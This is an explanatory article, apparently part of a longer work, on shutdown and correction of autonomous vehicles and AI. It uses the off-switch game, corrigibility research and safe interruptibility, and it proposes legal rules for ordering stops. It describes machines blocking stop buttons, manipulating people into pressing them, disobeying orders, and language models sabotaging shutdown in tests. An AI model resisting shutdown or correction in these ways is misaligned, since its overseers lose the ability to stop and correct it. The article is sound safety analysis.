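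Merlin has also automated part of its communication with air traffic control. Its flight control computer directs the aircraft's path, while a separate system uses machine learning to interpret controllers' spoken instructions and generate replies. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the machine-learning system can turn an instruction about heading, altitude or speed into a command for the flight computer. In August 2026, New Zealand's aviation regulator, which leads the certification work, completed a review of how Merlin had tested both systems. The regulator and Merlin have also agreed on what evidence the machine-learning part will need, but the system is not yet certified.

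If its control link fails, an aircraft that understands speech can still receive instructions from controllers over the ordinary radio. But the controller's words also affect the flight more directly. Human pilots are expected to answer "unable" if an instruction would take them into a hill or a thunderstorm, because pilots, not controllers, have final authority. For Merlin's system to do the same, it must check each instruction against terrain, weather and fuel before acting on it. Otherwise, a person must approve the instruction first, and a failed link may make that person unreachable.

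## The off-switch game: when a machine does better to let itself be stopped

An aircraft that can answer "unable" to a controller needs some way to tell which instructions to refuse, and so does a driverless car with a stop button that any passenger can press. Engineers usually settle such cases one by one, with a force threshold, a delay or a switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked more generally when a machine that always picks the action it expects to turn out best will leave its own off switch working.

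A machine needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because almost any task goes unfinished if the machine is off. Today's autopilots do not reason about their off switches, but engineers can use the off-switch game to calculate the value of deferring to a person and so decide whether an automated function should wait for one.

### Acting, switching off or asking

The game has one person and one machine. The machine is considering an action worth *u* to the person, where *u* is positive if the action would help them and negative if it would harm them. The machine aims to do what is best for the person, but it knows only how likely each value of *u* is.

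| Choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The machine goes ahead without asking | E[u], the average of u weighted by probability |
| Switch off | The machine does nothing | 0 |
| Defer | The machine proposes the action, and the person allows it or switches the machine off | Depends on the person |

A rational person who knows u allows the action exactly when u is positive. Deferring then yields u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, which mathematicians write as max(u, 0). Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. The same holds for the averages, so

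E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

Deferring to such a person is therefore never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better if u could be either positive or negative, because the person's decision then supplies information the machine lacks.

Suppose a driverless car is waiting behind a stopped lorry and proposes to drive round it. The move is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, perhaps because the car can't see what is coming the other way. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Deferring to a human who allows every good move and blocks every bad one is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected harm the human prevents.

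### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, whether the move is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 when e is below about 0.46, so even a person who is wrong four times in ten is worth asking. At e = 0.5 the person's decisions are no better than chance, and deferring is worth half as much as acting.

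The result depends heavily on how confident the machine is. The next table uses the same payoffs, +10 and −20, and varies only the probability that the move is good.

| Probability that the move is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring wins if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
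| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, and does better by bypassing anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a version in which the person first communicates some preferences. Unless the person is fully rational, the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. This is a problem when the certainty is misplaced. MCAS treated one vane's reading as certain, although it did not calculate anything like u.

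Designers can't solve this by making the machine uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that too much uncertainty reduces that value more when the machine has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

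They also assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. That may be too optimistic for vehicles, where people often make the most important decisions amid alarms, with little time and misleading instruments. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption and allows any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. The machine's choice then depends on only five statistics.

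Some people should not have the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car may have a fault, but the toddler could not recognise it or respond sensibly, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

### What a moving vehicle changes

The game gives shutdown a value of zero, which is reasonable for a car standing behind a lorry. Suppose the car is in fast traffic, where switching it off has a value of −15 because it would stop in a live lane. A person who knows this should still switch it off when carrying on has a value of −20.

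If the person errs 20% of the time, they will stop the car in 38% of cases, rightly in 24% and needlessly in 14%. Ignoring the penalty for stopping, deferring would be worth 7 − 13 × 0.2 = 4.4. With a penalty of 15 for each stop, it is worth 4.4 − 0.38 × 15 = −1.3. Acting is still worth 1, so the car does better to act without asking.

Human error reduces the value of deferring mainly through needless stops. With a human who made no mistakes, deferring would be worth 2.5, even though each stop loses 15. Needless stops reduce that value by 3.5, because each turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 15. Missed stops reduce it by only 0.3, because each turns a loss of 15 into a loss of 20.

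| Cost of a shutdown | Value of deferring if the human errs 20% of the time | Deferring wins if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 46% of the time |
| 5 | 2.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 18% |
| 15 | −1.3 | 8% |

A good fallback reduces the loss from a shutdown. If the car can reach the hard shoulder by itself, a needless stop may waste a few minutes instead of causing a crash. With a 20% error rate, deferring becomes the better choice again once that loss falls below about 9. Engineers who improve the fallback can therefore give people more authority, even if those people judge no better than before.

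In the game, the machine also loses nothing by waiting for an answer. A car approaching an obstacle may not have time to wait, and an unconscious pilot cannot answer.

### Obeying people who are sometimes wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extended the problem from shutdown to orders of every kind. Their robot uses the orders a person has given so far to estimate what that person wants. They proved that if the person sometimes gives bad orders, the best robot of this type can outperform one that always obeys only by sometimes disobeying, and that it does so. In their example, a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

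The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

Suppose a car models its passengers as wanting only to save time and money. A passenger who feels sick asks it to leave the motorway for a slower and more expensive road. Because that road is worse on both counts, the car would treat the request as a mistake and refuse.

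As a partial remedy, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders regardless of its estimate, and check how often the estimate would have led to the same action. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when the model was incomplete and did not worsen them when it was complete.

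They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. That advice works best where people can undo a bad order. A needless detour adds a few minutes to a trip, but a swerve into a lorry may be fatal, which is why UN Regulation 157 lets a car suppress the driver's steering when a collision is imminent.

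### Why uncertainty may not be enough

A year before the off-switch game appeared, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that uncertainty alone would not make a machine accept correction. They call a machine *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

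Their example is a machine whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. A delivery drone could be uncertain in the same unhelpful way if it did not know which customers were in the greatest hurry but was certain that only deliveries matter. It would learn nothing about the customers from an order to stop, and stopping would only make the parcels late.

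The off-switch game avoids this by making the machine's goal whatever the person really values and treating the person's use of the switch as evidence of what that is. This is a good answer if the designers build it correctly. Soares and colleagues worried about mistakes in that step, because a machine that draws the wrong conclusions from people's behaviour may resist having its method corrected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. In their game, the switch is the machine's only source of information about u. A machine with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

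Soares and colleagues also examined the more direct approach of rewarding the machine for shutting down when somebody presses a button. The difficulty is choosing the size of the reward. Suppose completing a flight is worth 10 and there is a 30% chance that somebody will press the button.

- If shutdown earns 2, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Blocking the button at a cost of 1 is worth 9, so the machine blocks it.
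- If shutdown earns 15, leaving the button alone is worth 11.5. Spending 1 on alarming behaviour that raises the chance of a press to 90% is worth 13.5, so the machine misbehaves in order to be stopped.
- If shutdown earns 10, the machine expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and interfering in either direction only wastes 1.

The last setting makes the machine indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to block the button or keep it working. An indifferent drone would not spend effort reporting a broken stop receiver, so it would not be fully corrigible.

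Designers can also rank the stop command above every other goal. Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can rule out disobeying a shutdown command in every case, because a large enough reward for the task would outweigh it. An absolute ranking solves that problem, but Benavoli and colleagues add that it works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. Soares and colleagues likewise assumed that programmers could specify a safe shutdown, and admitted that this was unrealistic. Specifying what counts as a safe shutdown is a large part of designing one for a vehicle.

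Soares and colleagues argue against building a machine that has a reason to resist shutdown and then restraining it, since a sufficiently capable machine might get around the restraint. The X-62A's safety trips do restrain its learned controller from outside, but this is reasonable because the controller can only propose flight commands. Soares and colleagues agree that simple machines are easy to shut down. The problem they describe arises when a machine can consider disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people who might shut it down.

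### Learning from interruptions

A machine may also come to avoid being stopped without reasoning about its switch, because interruptions affect what it learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Suppose a car learns routes by trial and error. One route gives a reward of 10, but a safety driver stops the car there on half its trips, and those trips give no reward. Another route gives 7 without interruptions. A car that learns from its average reward will value the first route at 5 and switch to the second. If it could disable the safety driver's brake, it might learn to do that instead.

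Perez writes that Orseau and Armstrong showed that a learner can come to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and that only some learning methods can be made safe in this respect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that these include *off-policy* learning, in which the machine estimates the value of its best behaviour even when it is made to behave differently. A car that learns this way would still value the first route at 10. If the interruptions are too frequent, however, the car will never learn what happens without them.

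Engineers sometimes want a machine to learn from interruptions. If the safety driver keeps braking because the car takes a junction too fast, the car should change its behaviour there. In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the action was bad, whereas Orseau and Armstrong's method prevents stops from affecting what the machine learns. Engineers could combine the two by reviewing the stops themselves and correcting the reward where the driver was right. This problem does not arise during flight if engineers froze the controller after training, because it no longer learns.

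In controlled tests that Perez reviews, some current language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after being explicitly told to allow shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, so they do not show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Perez concludes that a stop must depend on controls that the AI cannot alter, as it does on the X-62A.

Perez classes only two of 1,213 reported AI incidents as a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. A car can do that without any incentive to avoid being stopped, for example if it misreads the officer's signals.

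### Who may order a stop, and who pays for a wrongful one

The game assumes one person with one switch and an undisputed right to use it. Perez, a law professor, argues that the law must settle whose knowledge counts, who may order a stop, and what evidence they need. A remote stop command needs authentication too. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

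Railways have well-developed rules for when a passenger can stop a train. On current British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. A passenger's authority therefore depends on the consequences of stopping. The system can fail if nobody responds to the alarm. In 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground train pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

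Regulators can stop a whole fleet on limited evidence. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and before investigators had established the cause. China and the European Union had already acted. The FAA's order took effect immediately but let aircraft in the air continue to their next planned landing. Each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again. A regulator can also restrict how vehicles are used without taking them off the road. In 2023, a US recall of about two million Teslas used a software update to add warnings and restrictions to Autosteer.

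The law is much less settled for AI systems in general. The EU's AI Act requires a stop function, and organisations that use high-risk systems must suspend use if they have reason to suspect certain risks. But the Act doesn't specify who may order somebody else's system to stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Perez proposes emergency orders that name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, set conditions for restarting and expire unless renewed. Anyone affected would get a prompt review.

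For vehicles, the lack of a working stop may matter more than the lack of legal authority. Perez found 64 incidents of physical harm in which a stop was possible in principle but missing. The technology was missing in 51 of them and the legal authority in 13. The sample includes only reported incidents, and two language models did the first round of classification. They agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez resolved their disagreements.

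Current AI law also doesn't settle who pays when a stop turns out to be wrong, and the costs can be large. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the halt because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued a second order that did the same thing. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

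British railways fine passengers who use an alarm without reasonable cause, which discourages pranks without punishing honest mistakes. A similar rule would suit a robotaxi's stop button. Making passengers pay for every needless stop would discourage them from pressing the button when they saw real danger, while holding remote staff liable only for missed stops would encourage them to stop cars too readily. With the example's 20% error rate, needless stops and missed stops do about the same harm when the car is standing still, but in fast traffic needless stops do more than ten times as much. There is a good case for making the company pay for honest mistakes, because it designs the fallback and so is usually best placed to reduce that harm.
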